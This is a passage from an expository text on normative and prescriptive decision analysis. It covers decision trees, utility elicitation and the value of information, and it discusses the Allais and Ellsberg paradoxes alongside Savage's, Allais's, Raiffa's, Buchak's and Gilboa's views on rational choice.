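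A decision tree shows choices and uncertain events in the order they occur. By convention, a square stands for a choice and a circle for an uncertain event. The firm's tree starts with a square and two branches. The licensing branch ends at $200,000. The launch branch leads to a circle, which splits into a gain of $900,000 and a loss of $200,000. The analyst writes the total amount of money at the end of each path, so losing $200 and then gaining $1,200 counts the same as gaining $500 twice, although people tend to see the two very differently.

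Trees soon become unwieldy, since ten yes-or-no events in a row make 1,024 paths. An influence diagram is more compact, with one node for each choice or uncertain event and arrows showing which may affect which. *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (Heckerman, 1991) uses the example of Mr Holmes, whose neighbour phones to say that his burglar alarm is ringing. Holmes then hears on the radio about an earthquake, which could have set off the alarm. He must decide whether to rush home or stay for a sales meeting. No arrow runs from the burglary to the phone call, because a burglary affects the call only by setting off the alarm. Leaving out arrows like this reduces the number of probabilities Holmes needs for the five uncertain events (earthquake, burglary, alarm, newscast and call) from 31 to ten. On Heckerman's figures, the call raises the probability of a burglary from 0.3 per cent to about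 1.2 per cent, and the news of the earthquake brings it back below 0.5 per cent. *R&D Analyst* (Regan and Holtzman, 1992) describes a commercial program that guides research managers through building such a diagram.

### Putting a number on success

"The launch succeeds" is too vague to have a probability. Analysts check whether an event is defined precisely enough with the clarity test, which asks whether a clairvoyant who knows the whole future could say if the event happened. Heckerman applies it to "it will rain at Stanford next Monday". He sharpens this to the event that most people in the campus coffee house at nine that evening, among those willing to vote, will say it rained somewhere on campus between sunrise and sunset. The firm might define success as a profit of at least $500,000 within three years. The $900,000 in the tree then stands for a range of good results.

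The analyst can now ask the sales manager to choose between two bets on the same prize. She can bet that the launch will succeed, or that she will draw a red ball from an urn in which 50 of the 100 balls are red. If she prefers the urn, the analyst reduces the number of red balls until she no longer cares which bet she has. If that happens at 40, her probability of success is 0.4. The analyst can also break the event into parts. If she thinks the product has a 0.8 chance of passing its safety tests, and a 0.5 chance of selling well if it passes, her probability of success is again 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

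The two methods often disagree. Raiffa and his colleagues learned to ask the question both ways, and they told experts to expect contradictions and to treat them as a reason to think harder. They also found that experts were usually overconfident, a bias that analysts try to correct with practice and feedback. When critics complained that this was a weak foundation for a calculation, Savage replied, "Better to construct a building on shifting sands than on a void." That is a good answer to statisticians who wanted to exclude judgement altogether, but it is less convincing to a manager who trusts her instincts, because she is already using her judgement.

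### Finding the certainty equivalent

Utilities come from questions about certainty equivalents. McNamee and Celona start by giving two sums arbitrary utilities, for example 0 for nothing and 1 for $10,000. They then ask what sure amount the client values exactly as much as a 70 per cent chance of $10,000. If the answer is $5,000, then

u(5,000) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

A few more questions of this kind give enough points to draw a curve.

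Many of these curves are close to

u(x) = 1 − exp(−x/R),

where R is the client's risk tolerance in dollars. The larger R is, the straighter the curve and the less the client minds risk. A risk-neutral client, who cares only about expected value, has an infinite R. A quick way to estimate R is to ask for the largest sum such that the client would accept an even chance of winning it or losing half of it. Someone who would just accept an even chance of gaining $500,000 or losing $250,000 has a risk tolerance of roughly $500,000. (If the formula fits the client perfectly, this question underestimates R by about 4 per cent.)

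Analysts ask about probabilities and utilities separately so that nobody counts caution twice. In McNamee and Celona's running case, the president of Positronics reluctantly let his managers see his utility curve. They were surprised to find him willing to take much bigger risks than they had assumed, and realised that they had been discarding ventures he might have liked. He had often turned projects down because he thought the people presenting them had exaggerated the chance of success, not because he disliked the risk. In the new-product example, if the sales manager believes the probability is 0.4 but reports 0.35 to be safe, that difference alone is enough to make a risk-neutral firm license the product instead of launching it.

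Money is often only one of several aims. Raiffa spent the summer of 1964 reviewing reports at RAND, a research institute, and found that many of them neglected competing objectives and that "the hard drove out the soft". With his student Ralph Keeney he developed multi-attribute utility theory, which gives each aim its own utility scale and combines the scales. In the simplest version the total is a weighted sum of the utilities, k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + … + kₙuₙ. This requires that the value of doing well on one aim does not depend on how well the client does on the others. For example, Mr Johnson is choosing between a distant job at $90,000 and a job near his family at $70,000. Salary utility runs evenly from 0 at $65,000 to 1 at $90,000, and closeness to family is either 0 or 1. If salary has weight k and closeness 1 − k, the distant job scores k and the nearby one 0.2k + (1 − k). The distant job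 scores higher if k is greater than 5/9, which means that living near his family is worth less than $20,000 a year to him. The weights depend on the ranges, so the importance of salary can't be judged without knowing how much salary is at stake. Raiffa and his wife used a primitive version with ten objectives to decide whether he should leave Columbia for Harvard, and Harvard scored much higher.

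### Launch or license

To calculate the answer, the analyst works backwards from the ends of the tree, replacing each circle with its expected utility and each square with its best branch. For a risk-neutral firm, the launch is worth

0.4 × 900,000 − 0.6 × 200,000 = $240,000,

which is better than the $200,000 licence. For a firm with a risk tolerance of $500,000, the expected utility of launching is

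0.4(1 − e^(−1.8)) + 0.6(1 − e^(0.4)) ≈ 0.039,

while licensing has a utility of 1 − e^(−0.4) ≈ 0.330. The certainty equivalent of the launch is the sum of money whose utility is 0.039, which is

−500,000 × ln(1 − 0.039) ≈ $20,000.

So this firm should license. It would give up a venture worth $240,000 on average for anything over about $20,000 in cash.

A sensitivity analysis shows how much the advice depends on numbers that nobody knows exactly:

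| Risk tolerance R | Certainty equivalent of launching | Probability of success needed to justify launching |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (risk-neutral) | $240,000 | 0.36 |
| $3.5 million | about $200,000 | 0.40 |
| $1 million | $110,000 | 0.49 |
| $500,000 | $20,000 | 0.62 |
| $250,000 | −$74,000 | 0.81 |

The advice changes at a risk tolerance of about $3.5 million. If the sales manager's estimate of the probability of success could be anywhere between 0.35 and 0.5, the firm with a tolerance of $500,000 doesn't need a better estimate, because it should license throughout that range. But the risk-neutral firm's decision would change if the probability were slightly lower, the gain were less than $800,000, or the loss were more than about $267,000.

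The formula for utility is an approximation. McNamee and Celona trust it only when no outcome is much larger than R, and here the $900,000 outcome is nearly twice the R of $500,000. When the stakes are that high, they want the client to look at the probabilities of the outcomes as well as the utility function. They also give a shortcut for the certainty equivalent: subtract the variance divided by 2R from the expected value. At R = $3.5 million, the shortcut gives about $198,500, very close to the formula's result. At R = $500,000, it gives a loss of about $50,000, whereas the formula gives a gain of $20,000. The advice to license is still safe, because R would have to be seven times larger to overturn it.

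A company's risk tolerance is hard to determine. In the 1970s, answers from the top managers of three large oil and chemical companies put it at 15 to 17 per cent of shareholders' equity, and one of McNamee and Celona's rules of thumb sets it at a sixth of equity. By that rule, the firm should launch if its equity is more than about $21 million.

Finance theorists would usually object that a publicly traded company should not be cautious about a single project. Its shareholders own many other shares, so the risks of particular projects largely cancel out for them, and managers should go by expected value after allowing for market-wide risk. McNamee and Celona reply that a failed project also hurts employees and suppliers, who cannot spread their risks as easily and may want compensation for bearing them. This could justify some caution, but it doesn't determine how much. If the small firm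 belongs to one family, the objection hardly applies.

### Paying to find out

Before choosing, the firm could try to learn more. Suppose that someone could tell it for certain whether the launch would succeed. It would launch after good news and license after bad news, so before hearing the news a risk-neutral firm would expect

0.4 × 900,000 + 0.6 × 200,000 = $480,000.

Without the news, the firm expects $240,000, so perfect information is worth $240,000. No survey or trial can be worth more than that to the firm.

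The firm with a risk tolerance of $500,000 should pay less for the information, about $179,000, even though it is more cautious. Without the information, it would choose the licence, which is already safe. The information gives it a 40 per cent chance of making $700,000 more than the licence would bring, but it discounts that chance heavily because it is a gamble. The risk-neutral firm would otherwise launch, so the information protects it from a likely loss.

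The calculation for the cautious firm is simple because exponential utility has what Heckerman calls the delta property. If every prize in a lottery goes up by the same amount, the certainty equivalent goes up by that amount too. The analyst can therefore find the value of information by subtracting the certainty equivalent without it from the certainty equivalent with it. With other utility functions, the analyst has to put a price for the information into the tree and adjust it until buying and not buying are equally good. But the delta property also means that getting richer never makes a person more willing to gamble, which is hard to believe over large changes in wealth. With Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, people do become more willing to gamble as they get richer.

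Real information is imperfect. Suppose that a trial in one city would give a good result 80 per cent of the time if the product is going to succeed, and 20 per cent of the time if it is going to fail. Raiffa's standard tree for such problems has four steps: choose whether to run the trial, see the result, choose what to do, and find out the truth. The trial gives a good result with probability

0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44.

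By Bayes's rule, a good result raises the probability of success to 0.32/0.44 ≈ 0.73, and a bad one lowers it to 0.08/0.56 ≈ 0.14. The risk-neutral firm should launch after a good result, which is then worth $600,000 on average, and license after a bad one. Its overall expected value is

0.44 × 600,000 + 0.56 × 200,000 = $376,000,

so the trial is worth up to $136,000. To the cautious firm it is worth only about $49,000.

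### Going round again

The steps rarely happen in this order. Regan and Holtzman say that building a model with a group of experts is more like "a meandering river than an airport runway". McNamee and Celona recommend starting with a crude model, seeing which numbers affect the choice, improving those and ignoring the rest, and stopping when further refinement would not be worth the effort. This partly answers Baron's objection that calculation takes time, although the analyst has to guess what the refinement would be worth.

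Many clients never need a full set of utilities. Bell and colleagues describe a client who can't decide whether some quantity is 10, 15 or 20. If the decision would change only at 40, the client can stop worrying about the exact value. In another case, a company called Positronics was choosing how much to bid for a contract. Its president's estimate of his own risk tolerance changed each time he made one, so he asked the analysts to repeat the calculation for a range of values. A bid of $500,000 was best for any tolerance above about $120,000.

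Gilboa and colleagues go further and treat the theory as a framework for a conversation, which can range from the analyst calculating the right answer to her only challenging the client's reasoning. They think such conversations are a better use of the theory in most business decisions, because few managers outside finance and some capital-intensive industries use the full method. A manager facing a war or a financial crisis has no good statistics and may not be able to list all the possibilities. But the looser the conversation, the harder it is to separate what the theory contributed from what a sensible friend could have contributed without it.

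The result of a client's choice is a poor guide to whether the choice was good. A risk-neutral firm that launches has a 60% chance of losing money, even if all its numbers are right. Heckerman defines a good decision as one that fits the decision maker's preferences and information. McNamee and Celona complain that companies often look for someone to blame after bad luck.

### Ms Jones and the hundred balls

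Bell and colleagues work through a harder problem than the firm's, which was mostly about money. It is based on an experiment that McNeil and colleagues (1982) reported in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*. The subjects were 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians. They imagined that they had lung cancer and chose between surgery (treatment A) and radiation (treatment B). Of 100 people who have treatment A, 90 survive the treatment, 70 are alive after one year and 38 after five years. Of 100 who have treatment B, all survive the treatment, 79 are alive after one year and 26 after five.

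Some subjects saw these figures as numbers of survivors, and others saw them as numbers of deaths. Among those who read about survivors, 37 per cent chose Treatment B, compared with 61 per cent of those who read about deaths. This is a framing effect, a change of choice caused by describing the same options in different words. The effect appeared in all three groups, so medical training did not remove it.

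An analyst might try to avoid the problem by giving both descriptions together. Bell and colleagues report that people who saw both chose much as if they had seen only the deaths. But in *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, subjects who saw both leaned towards surgery, like those who saw only the survivors. A study in the review *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients* also found that people who saw both chose like those who saw the positive description, though it compared different treatments. Giving both descriptions is more complete, but it is not guaranteed to be neutral.

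Bell and colleagues therefore try to simplify the choice itself. They imagine a patient, Ms Jones, and an urn containing 100 balls. Each ball has two labels, one showing what will happen to her if she has chosen A and the other what will happen if she has chosen B. She chooses a treatment and then draws a ball. They arrange the labels like this:

| Number of balls | Label for A | Label for B |
|---|---|---|
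| 20 | Dies within the first year | Dies within the first year |
| 32 | Dies between years one and five | Dies between years one and five |
| 26 | Lives more than five years | Lives more than five years |
| 1 | Dies during treatment | Dies within the first year |
| 9 | Dies during treatment | Dies between years one and five |
| 12 | Lives more than five years | Dies between years one and five |

The two labels are the same on the first 78 balls, so her choice makes no difference there. By the sure-thing principle, she can consider only the remaining 22. With A, 10 of these mean death during treatment and 12 mean more than five years of life. With B, one means death within the first year but not during treatment, and 21 mean death between years one and five.

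The analyst then makes A slightly worse and B slightly better. A becomes 11 balls for death during treatment and 11 for living more than five years, and B becomes 22 balls for death between years one and five. The analyst asks Ms Jones whether, if she were certain to die between one and five years from now, she would exchange that for an even chance of dying during treatment or living more than five years. She says she would. She therefore prefers the worsened A to the improved B, so she should prefer A in the original problem.

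The algebra shows how much her answer settles. Give death during treatment a utility of 0 and living more than five years a utility of 1. Let m be the utility of dying between years one and five, and k the utility of dying within the first year. Then

EU(A) − EU(B) = 0.12 − 0.21m − 0.01k.

Accepting the even gamble means that m is less than 0.5. Since k is no greater than m, the difference is then always positive and A is better. If she had refused the gamble, B would not necessarily have been better, because A is the right choice for any m below about 0.545. She would then have needed to answer another question.

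The method replaces a confusing table with one question she can think about. It may not remove the framing effect, because her answer may still depend on the wording. "An even chance of dying during treatment" may frighten people in a way that "an even chance of surviving" would not, so a careful analyst would ask the question both ways.

### Regret as part of the outcome

Ms Jones might have a different objection. If she chooses A and draws a ball, she might also be told what the B label says. Comparing what she got with what she could have had might affect how she feels, and the analyst's simplification leaves this out.

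When outcomes are described only by length of life, expected utility depends on how many balls carry each A label and how many carry each B label, not on which labels share a ball. Regret depends heavily on that pairing, which the analyst made up, since figures for two groups of patients don't show how the same patient would have fared under both treatments. A real patient who has surgery never learns what radiation would have done for her, so if Ms Jones is troubled by the thought of reading the second label, the analyst can tell her that no such label exists.

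She may still dread having chosen the treatment that kills her. Bell and colleagues compare regret to missing a plane through your own fault, because you took a shortcut to the airport when the usual route would have got you there on time. They distinguish this from disappointment, which comes from getting less than you expected. Some people would rather not know they are on the shortlist for a promotion, for instance, because it would raise their hopes.

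The analyst can include such feelings by describing the outcomes more fully, so that "dies during treatment" becomes "dies during treatment after turning down radiation". As with Ms Smith and her $2,000, it is worth asking how much the feeling really matters and whether the other option has regrets of its own. Here it does. If Ms Jones would see both labels, choosing A exposes her to regret on 10 of the balls and choosing B exposes her to regret on 12. Let s be the utility she loses through regret over A, and t the utility she loses through regret over B. The comparison becomes

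EU(A) − EU(B) = 0.12 − 0.21m − 0.01k − 0.10s + 0.12t.

Regret therefore counts against surgery only if s is more than 1.2 times t. That could well be true of someone who would blame herself more for dying on the operating table than for missing several years of life. The 78 balls still cancel, because she has nothing to regret when both labels are the same. The analyst can keep the simplified problem but should ask the 50–50 question again, this time telling her what she would learn afterwards about the option she turned down.

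Deciding which feelings to include in the calculation is harder. Bell and colleagues give the example of a programme that reduces the risk of a cancer from 18 to 14 per cent, and another that reduces a risk from 4 to 2 per cent. In populations of the same size, the first prevents twice as many cases, but people may prefer the second because it halves the risk. If they would also worry less with the second programme, an analyst could count that relief as a benefit, even though it rests on a misunderstanding. Bell and colleagues ask what criteria should decide which feelings to include, but do not propose any. The case for including regret is stronger than the case for including this kind of relief, because Ms Jones could understand all the figures and still feel regret.

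## Two views without a third category: follow the axioms, or change them

Bell and colleagues want to respect both the axioms and the client, so they have to keep deciding which of her feelings belong in the analysis. Two older positions avoid this problem and don't need a separate category of prescriptive models. Savage, Howard and, in 1961, Raiffa held that the axioms are themselves the advice, and that a person who finds she has broken one should change her choice. Allais held that if a careful person breaks an axiom, understands what she has done and stands by it, rationality does not require that axiom.

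### Savage's lottery tickets

In May 1952 Savage and Allais attended a conference on risk in Paris. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, recount how Allais put his gambles to Savage during a lunch break. Savage chose A and D, which contradicted the theory he had come to present. Two years later he published his second thoughts. He restated the gambles in dollars, as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets:

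| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| B | 0 | 2,500,000 | 500,000 |
| C | 500,000 | 500,000 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 2,500,000 | 0 |

If one of tickets 12 to 100 is drawn, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D, so those tickets give no reason to prefer either gamble in a pair. On the first eleven tickets, both choices are between a certain 500,000 dollars and a ten-in-eleven chance of 2,500,000. Savage asked himself whether he would give up an outright gift of 500,000 dollars for that chance, and found that he would not. He therefore kept his preference for A and switched from D to C. "I have corrected an error," he wrote, though he admitted that D still attracted him.

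Savage could also have satisfied the sure-thing principle by keeping D and switching from A to B. He made this change instead because he preferred the gift to the gamble, a preference the table helped him consult.

Savage granted that a preference cannot be mistaken in the ordinary sense, but he thought it could be mistaken in a subtler sense, which he illustrated with a man buying a car for $2,134.56. The man is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. Then he reflects that if he already owned the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio. Similarly, in the Allais gambles, one percentage point looks small between 89 and 90 per cent but large between 0 and 1. Savage did not explain why the second way of looking is the correct one. Perhaps the man's first judgement about the radio is sensible, and he would refuse to buy it later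 only because he is stingy.

Dietrich and colleagues looked for a mistake that Savage could have made at lunch and found none that would justify calling his first preference an error. He already knew every prize and every probability, and on his theory nothing else matters, so he learned nothing relevant from the table. They conclude that he trusted his second preference because he approved of the frame in which he had formed it. That is natural for someone whose theory consists of acts, states and outcomes. Another person could follow the same steps, notice that she now prefers both C to D and D to C, and give up the preference that Savage kept.

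Mongin also reports Ole Hagen's 1972 objection that Savage's table is only one way to assign the prizes to tickets. Another gamble, D′, could pay 2,500,000 dollars on tickets 91 to 100 instead of 2 to 11. D′ has the same probabilities as D, but removing shared tickets no longer makes the choice between C and D′ match the choice between A and B.

This objection is weaker than it looks. Anyone who cares only about prizes and their probabilities is indifferent between D and D′. If she comes to prefer C to D because of Savage's table, transitivity commits her to preferring C to D′. To avoid this she must either give up transitivity or care about which tickets pay, as Ms Jones might if she feared reading the second label on her ball. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) proposes shifting the dispute from independence to transitivity and the principle that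 only the probabilities of outcomes matter. Allais accepted both, so he had to reject the sure-thing principle.

### Raiffa's coin

The next famous challenge came in 1961 from the economist Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. One urn contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion, and another contains 50 of each. A person wins 100 dollars if she draws the colour she bet on. Most of the people Ellsberg asked informally did not mind which colour they bet on, but for either colour they preferred to bet on the urn with the known proportion.

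No probabilities fit these preferences. If she thinks red is less likely from the unknown urn than from the known one, its probability there is below a half. Black from the unknown urn then has a probability above a half, so she should prefer it to black from the known urn. Yet Ellsberg saw the behaviour as "deliberate and orderly" rather than careless. He thought that such people had no definite probabilities for the unknown urn and did not want any. He noted that Raiffa preferred to infer that people needed "more drill" in the axioms.

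Raiffa also had an argument. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, present it with slightly different urns. The known urn has 49 white balls and 51 red ones, and the unknown urn has 100 balls, each green or yellow. A person may bet on white, green or yellow. Someone who dislikes unknown probabilities bets on white and has a 49 per cent chance of winning. Raiffa would tell her to toss a fair coin and bet on green if it lands heads and yellow if it lands tails. If the unknown urn contains g green balls, her chance of winning is

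½ × g/100 + ½ × (100 − g)/100 = ½,

whatever g may be. The coin turns the unknown urn into a known 50 per cent chance, which is better than white.

A similar argument applies to Ellsberg's original urns. Suppose a coin decides the colour, and the person chooses the urn before the toss. She would want the known urn whether the coin landed heads or tails, so it seems that she should want it before the toss. But with the coin, both urns offer exactly a 50 per cent chance. This version assumes that her preferences after each result of the toss determine what she should prefer before it, which is very close to the principle in dispute. The version with 49 white balls assumes less, because she only has to see that the coin and the urn together give a 50 per cent chance, and to prefer 50 per cent to 49.

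Raiffa's argument is therefore a good one against betting on white when a coin is available, but it does not show that she ought to have a probability for green. Suppose she judges each bet by the lowest chance of winning it could have. Green and yellow score 0, white scores 0.49 and the coin scores 0.5, so she takes Raiffa's advice but still breaks Savage's axioms whenever she has no coin. A coin would not have helped in Ellsberg's questions, because he fixed the colour and the urns in each comparison.

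She may also be unable to stick to the plan. If the coin lands heads, she has to bet on green, whose chances are unknown, and white looks better again. Kuzmics and colleagues point out that she may then want to keep tossing the coin. They offered some subjects a coin bet that the experimenter would carry out for them, but 20 of the 54 who saw only the standard instructions still chose white.

An expected utility maximiser does not need the coin, because by her own estimate either green or yellow has at least a 50 per cent chance, and she can bet on that colour. The coin helps only people who fall short of Savage's ideal. In Bell and colleagues' terms, Raiffa's argument for the norm therefore contains prescriptive advice, much like the option B that the analyst invented for Mr Johnson. The advice is even better if it includes asking a friend to toss the coin and place the bet.

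### The client who asks for help

By the early 1990s theorists had proposed several replacements for expected utility that fitted people's choices better. In 1992 Howard defended the traditional axioms as a standard for advice. He argued that people come to an analyst because they suspect that their unaided choices fall short, so an analyst who adjusts the standard to match those choices has nothing to offer them. The doctor in Brown's example, whose probabilities violated Bayes's rule, would gain nothing from a new version of the rule that fitted those probabilities. Gilboa and colleagues similarly hold that a normative theory is useful only if it changes how people act.

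This is a strong argument against copying what clients already do, but it does not favor the expected utility axioms over other standards. It equally supports any standard that sometimes departs from the client's own choices, including one that allows A and D. A client who hires an analyst because she cannot keep track of five uncertain events is not admitting that her reluctance to gamble a guaranteed fortune is a fault. Howard needs the further premise that clients would want to obey these particular axioms if they thought about them.

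His position is most convincing when everyone agrees on the goal and the only difficulty is calculation. Gilboa and colleagues imagine a manager who wants to assign 12 salespeople to 12 territories at the lowest travel cost. There are about 479 million possible assignments, and an algorithm can find one with the lowest cost. If the manager feels that her own plan is cheaper, she is wrong. But when an investor asks whether to buy a share, the theorist does not know the probabilities either. Gilboa and colleagues would let the theorist judge whether the investor's reasoning makes sense, and let the investor propose the decision and judge which probabilities are plausible.

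Someone who accepts all the axioms still needs a way to make their preferences fit them. Dietrich and colleagues draw on the philosopher John Broome, who complains that many writers think they "have finished their job when they have described requirements of rationality". A rule against holding two preferences together does not provide a way to get rid of one of them. On Broome's account, reasoning can create a new preference from old ones but cannot remove an old one. Savage reasoned his way to preferring C, and then found that he no longer preferred D. The tickets and the question about the gift made this possible, and neither is part of the sure-thing principle.

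If advice had to equal the ideal, it could not include devices like these, or a rule of thumb that leaves a busy client better off than a full calculation would. Analysts in Howard's own tradition use such aids, including clarity tests and influence diagrams, so his disagreement with Bell and colleagues is narrower than it first appears. Both sides use aids that are not part of the axioms, and both insist on the laws of probability. They differ over a client like Ms Smith, whose regret conflicts with her other answers. Under Howard's argument, an analyst has no reason to relax the standard for her, whereas Bell and colleagues leave open whether the framework should change.

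### Allais's rational man

Mongin reconstructs Allais's argument from the 1953 article in four steps. The first is that expected utility theory does not describe how real people behave. Hardly anyone in Paris disputed this, and the economist Paul Samuelson, who defended the theory, called the theory "rather insignificant" as an explanation of behaviour. The remaining question is whether a rational person would follow it. The second step is that deriving the theory from axioms cannot settle this question, because one can also ask whether a rational person would follow the axioms.

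Allais then defined a rational person minimally, as someone who ranks her options consistently, uses objective probabilities where they exist and never prefers a stochastically dominated lottery. These conditions do not imply expected utility. Finally, he observed how people whom others agree to be rational behave, which he called "the experimental definition of rationality". He held that some of them, if they are prudent, choose A and D.

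Samuelson's remark also counts against Wade Hands's suggestion that economists began to call the theory normative as a defence against experiments. Samuelson had given up the descriptive claim before anyone ran an experiment on Allais's gambles. Unlike Mongin, Heukelom (2014), in *A history of the Allais paradox*, reads Allais as treating every axiom as an empirical claim that observations could refute. But when Allais told the conference what was at issue, he asked whether a rational man should follow the theory, and added, "The problem lies here and nowhere else." That fits Mongin's reading better, although the fourth step relies on observation.

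Allais gave two reasons for choosing A and D: certainty has a value of its own to a prudent person, and the chances in a lottery complement one another, so nobody can value them separately. Eleven chances in a hundred of winning 100 million francs have a different value in A, where the other 89 chances also pay 100 million, than in C, where the other 89 pay nothing. Allais also used this second reason to answer the coin argument for independence, an early form of which Samuelson presented in Paris. Samuelson asked what the person would want once part of the uncertainty had been resolved. Allais replied that she has to judge the lottery as a whole beforehand, and that by then it no longer exists as a whole.

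The French engineer Morlat offered the conference an example in which nothing is certain:

| Option | Guillotine | 1,000 francs | 2,000 francs | 1,000,000 francs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Q | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.50 |
| R | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0 |
| S | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Morlat said that many reasonable people prefer P to Q but S to R, because a risk of death of 49 per cent feels much like one of 50. Expected utility theory rules this out, since

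EU(P) − EU(Q) = EU(R) − EU(S) = 0.01[u(1,000) − u(death)] − 0.5[u(1,000,000) − u(2,000)].

The example may weaken Allais's case more than it helps. If a hundred people took each option, on average one more of them would die under Q than under P, and one more under S than under R. It is hard to see why the extra death should matter less in the second case. A person deciding only for herself might answer that an average over a hundred people need not guide her choice.

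Mongin separates two conclusions that Allais might have drawn. The weak one is that a rational person may choose A and D. This needs little more than the minimal definition, and it was enough to answer Samuelson, who had claimed that the axioms follow from the idea of rationality. The strong conclusion is that rationality sometimes requires a person to depart from expected utility. To support it, Mongin develops Allais's hints into a view of rationality as a quality of persons. A rational person governs her choices by general rules that she is prepared to answer for. If one of her rules puts certainty first in cases like this, and only A and D satisfy it, switching to C would be irrational for her.

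Allais had a poor method for identifying rational people. He put his questions to decision theorists and to his students at the École des Mines, and critics mocked him for confusing rationality with academic success. Mongin would ask subjects which general rules they endorse, and count as rational those whose final choices fit those rules. This is an improvement, but it would still count someone who consistently follows a bad rule as rational.

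### Weighting outcomes by rank

Anyone who wants to change the norm has to say what should replace it. One well-developed candidate, for lotteries with known probabilities, is rank-dependent utility, which the economist John Quiggin proposed in 1982. Buchak defends a closely related theory, risk-weighted expected utility, as an account of rational choice. To apply the formula, list the outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ. The value of the lottery is

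V(L) = u(x₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(p₃ + … + pₙ)[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The calculation starts with the worst outcome, since the person is sure to do at least that well. It then adds each improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. The function rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to expected utility. If r(p) = p², improvements get less weight than their probability, and the person is more cautious. For example, if her utility for money is the number of dollars, a coin toss for 50 or 150 dollars is worth 50 + ¼ × 100 = 75 dollars to her. Bernoulli could explain such caution only by saying that extra dollars mattered less to her, but here every dollar matters equally and the caution comes from how she weighs probabilities.

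For the Allais gambles, let r(p) = p², and let the utilities of nothing, 100 million and 500 million francs be 0, 1 and 2. Then

V(A) = 1

V(B) = r(0.99) × 1 + r(0.10) × (2 − 1) = 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901

V(C) = r(0.11) × 1 = 0.0121

V(D) = r(0.10) × 2 = 0.02.

She chooses A and D. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would choose B and D, because B's expected utility is 1.09 and A's is 1.

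To see where the difference comes from, let k be the utility of 500 million. She prefers A to B if

1 − r(0.99) > r(0.10)(k − 1),

and D to C if

r(0.10)(k − 1) > r(0.11) − r(0.10).

Under expected utility, 1 − r(0.99) and r(0.11) − r(0.10) are both 0.01, so no value of k satisfies both conditions. With r(p) = p², the differences are 0.0199 and 0.0021, so the last percentage point before certainty counts more than nine times as much as the step from 10 to 11 per cent. Any k between 1.21 and 2.99 then produces the Allais pair. The theory still rules out some choices, because if this person thought 500 million was five times as good as 100 million, she would have to choose B.

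Rank-dependent utility also meets Allais's minimal definition. It gives every lottery a single number, so preferences are transitive. Because r always rises with probability, a dominated lottery scores lower. The theory drops only one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, independence.

These preferences can lead the person to refuse free information. Suppose someone offers to tell her, for free, whether the winning ticket is among Savage's first eleven. If it is, she must choose between 100 million for certain, worth 1, and ten chances in eleven of 500 million, worth r(10/11) × 2 ≈ 1.65. She will take the gamble. If it is not, she gets 100 million whatever she does. Hearing the news first is therefore equivalent to choosing B, which she now values at 0.9901. Choosing A without the news is worth 1, so she would pay a little not to hear it. Buchak cites an argument by Peter Wakker that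 violating one of the axioms leads to refusing free information in this way. Someone who sides with Allais can reply that she should settle on A in advance and stick to it whatever she hears, but she would then have to turn down a gamble that she prefers at that point.

Buchak thinks the function r is up to the agent, just as her utilities are, which makes expected utility one of several permissible norms. When Ms Smith's answers conflict under expected utility, the analyst can point to the conflict and ask her to think again. If r is also hers to choose, the same answers may reflect a settled attitude to risk, and the analyst needs many more questions to distinguish that from confusion.

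### Gilboa's test

The economist Itzhak Gilboa lets each person decide which norm applies to her. In a definition that Dietrich and colleagues quote from a 2010 paper, behaviour is rational for someone if she does not wish to change it when "confronted with the analysis". It is irrational for her if she would regret it after hearing the theory explained. By this test, choosing D at lunch was irrational for Savage but rational for Allais, who knew all of Savage's arguments and kept to his choice.

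Gilboa still wants theorists to "go out and preach" the classical axioms. The theory succeeds as a norm if people change their choices after hearing the case for it. He recommends the axioms, as Savage did, but like Allais he lets people reject them. In a dialogue written with Rouziou and Sibony, he goes further for problems that are too vague for the classical model, such as whether Facebook should buy Instagram. The theorist in the dialogue offers several models, including one that considers only the worst case and one that compares the problem with past cases, and the client picks the one she finds comfortable.

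The test is attractive because it respects the person who has to live with the decision, but some people pass it too easily. Gilboa recognises, as Mongin notes, that it may classify people as rational when they are merely inert. Someone who cannot follow the algebra may also pass, since she sees no reason to change. The verdict could also depend on whether she hears Savage's case or Allais's, and on how well the speaker argues it. Savage would probably have rejected the test, because he thought his principle had a claim to universality, like a rule of logic, which holds even for someone who remains unconvinced.

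### Can behaviour change the norm?

Baron's warning against deriving norms from what people do would defeat an argument for dropping an axiom merely because many people break it, but none of these writers argues that way. Allais relied on the choices of people he had reason to think rational, and Gilboa relies on choices that people stand by after hearing an explanation. Buchak holds that only argument can establish the correct norm. Because human behaviour is generally successful, she thinks widespread departures from expected utility are a reason to re-examine the theory, but at most that.

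Savage gave considered judgement a similar role. He wrote that someone who has tentatively accepted a normative theory must study the cases where it seems to lead her astray, and decide for each whether to keep her first impression or accept what the theory implies. Mongin compares this to reflective equilibrium, the method in moral philosophy of adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they agree. Savage and Allais both used this method and reached opposite conclusions.

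Baron's warning still applies to Allais's fourth step, because people can reflect carefully without having heard the best argument. The reluctant subjects in Baron's vaccine studies might well have seemed like thoughtful people standing by a considered choice, yet his Golden Rule argument removed most of the reluctance. If Baron was right about vaccines, a theorist who had revised the norm to suit those subjects would have made their mistake part of the norm.

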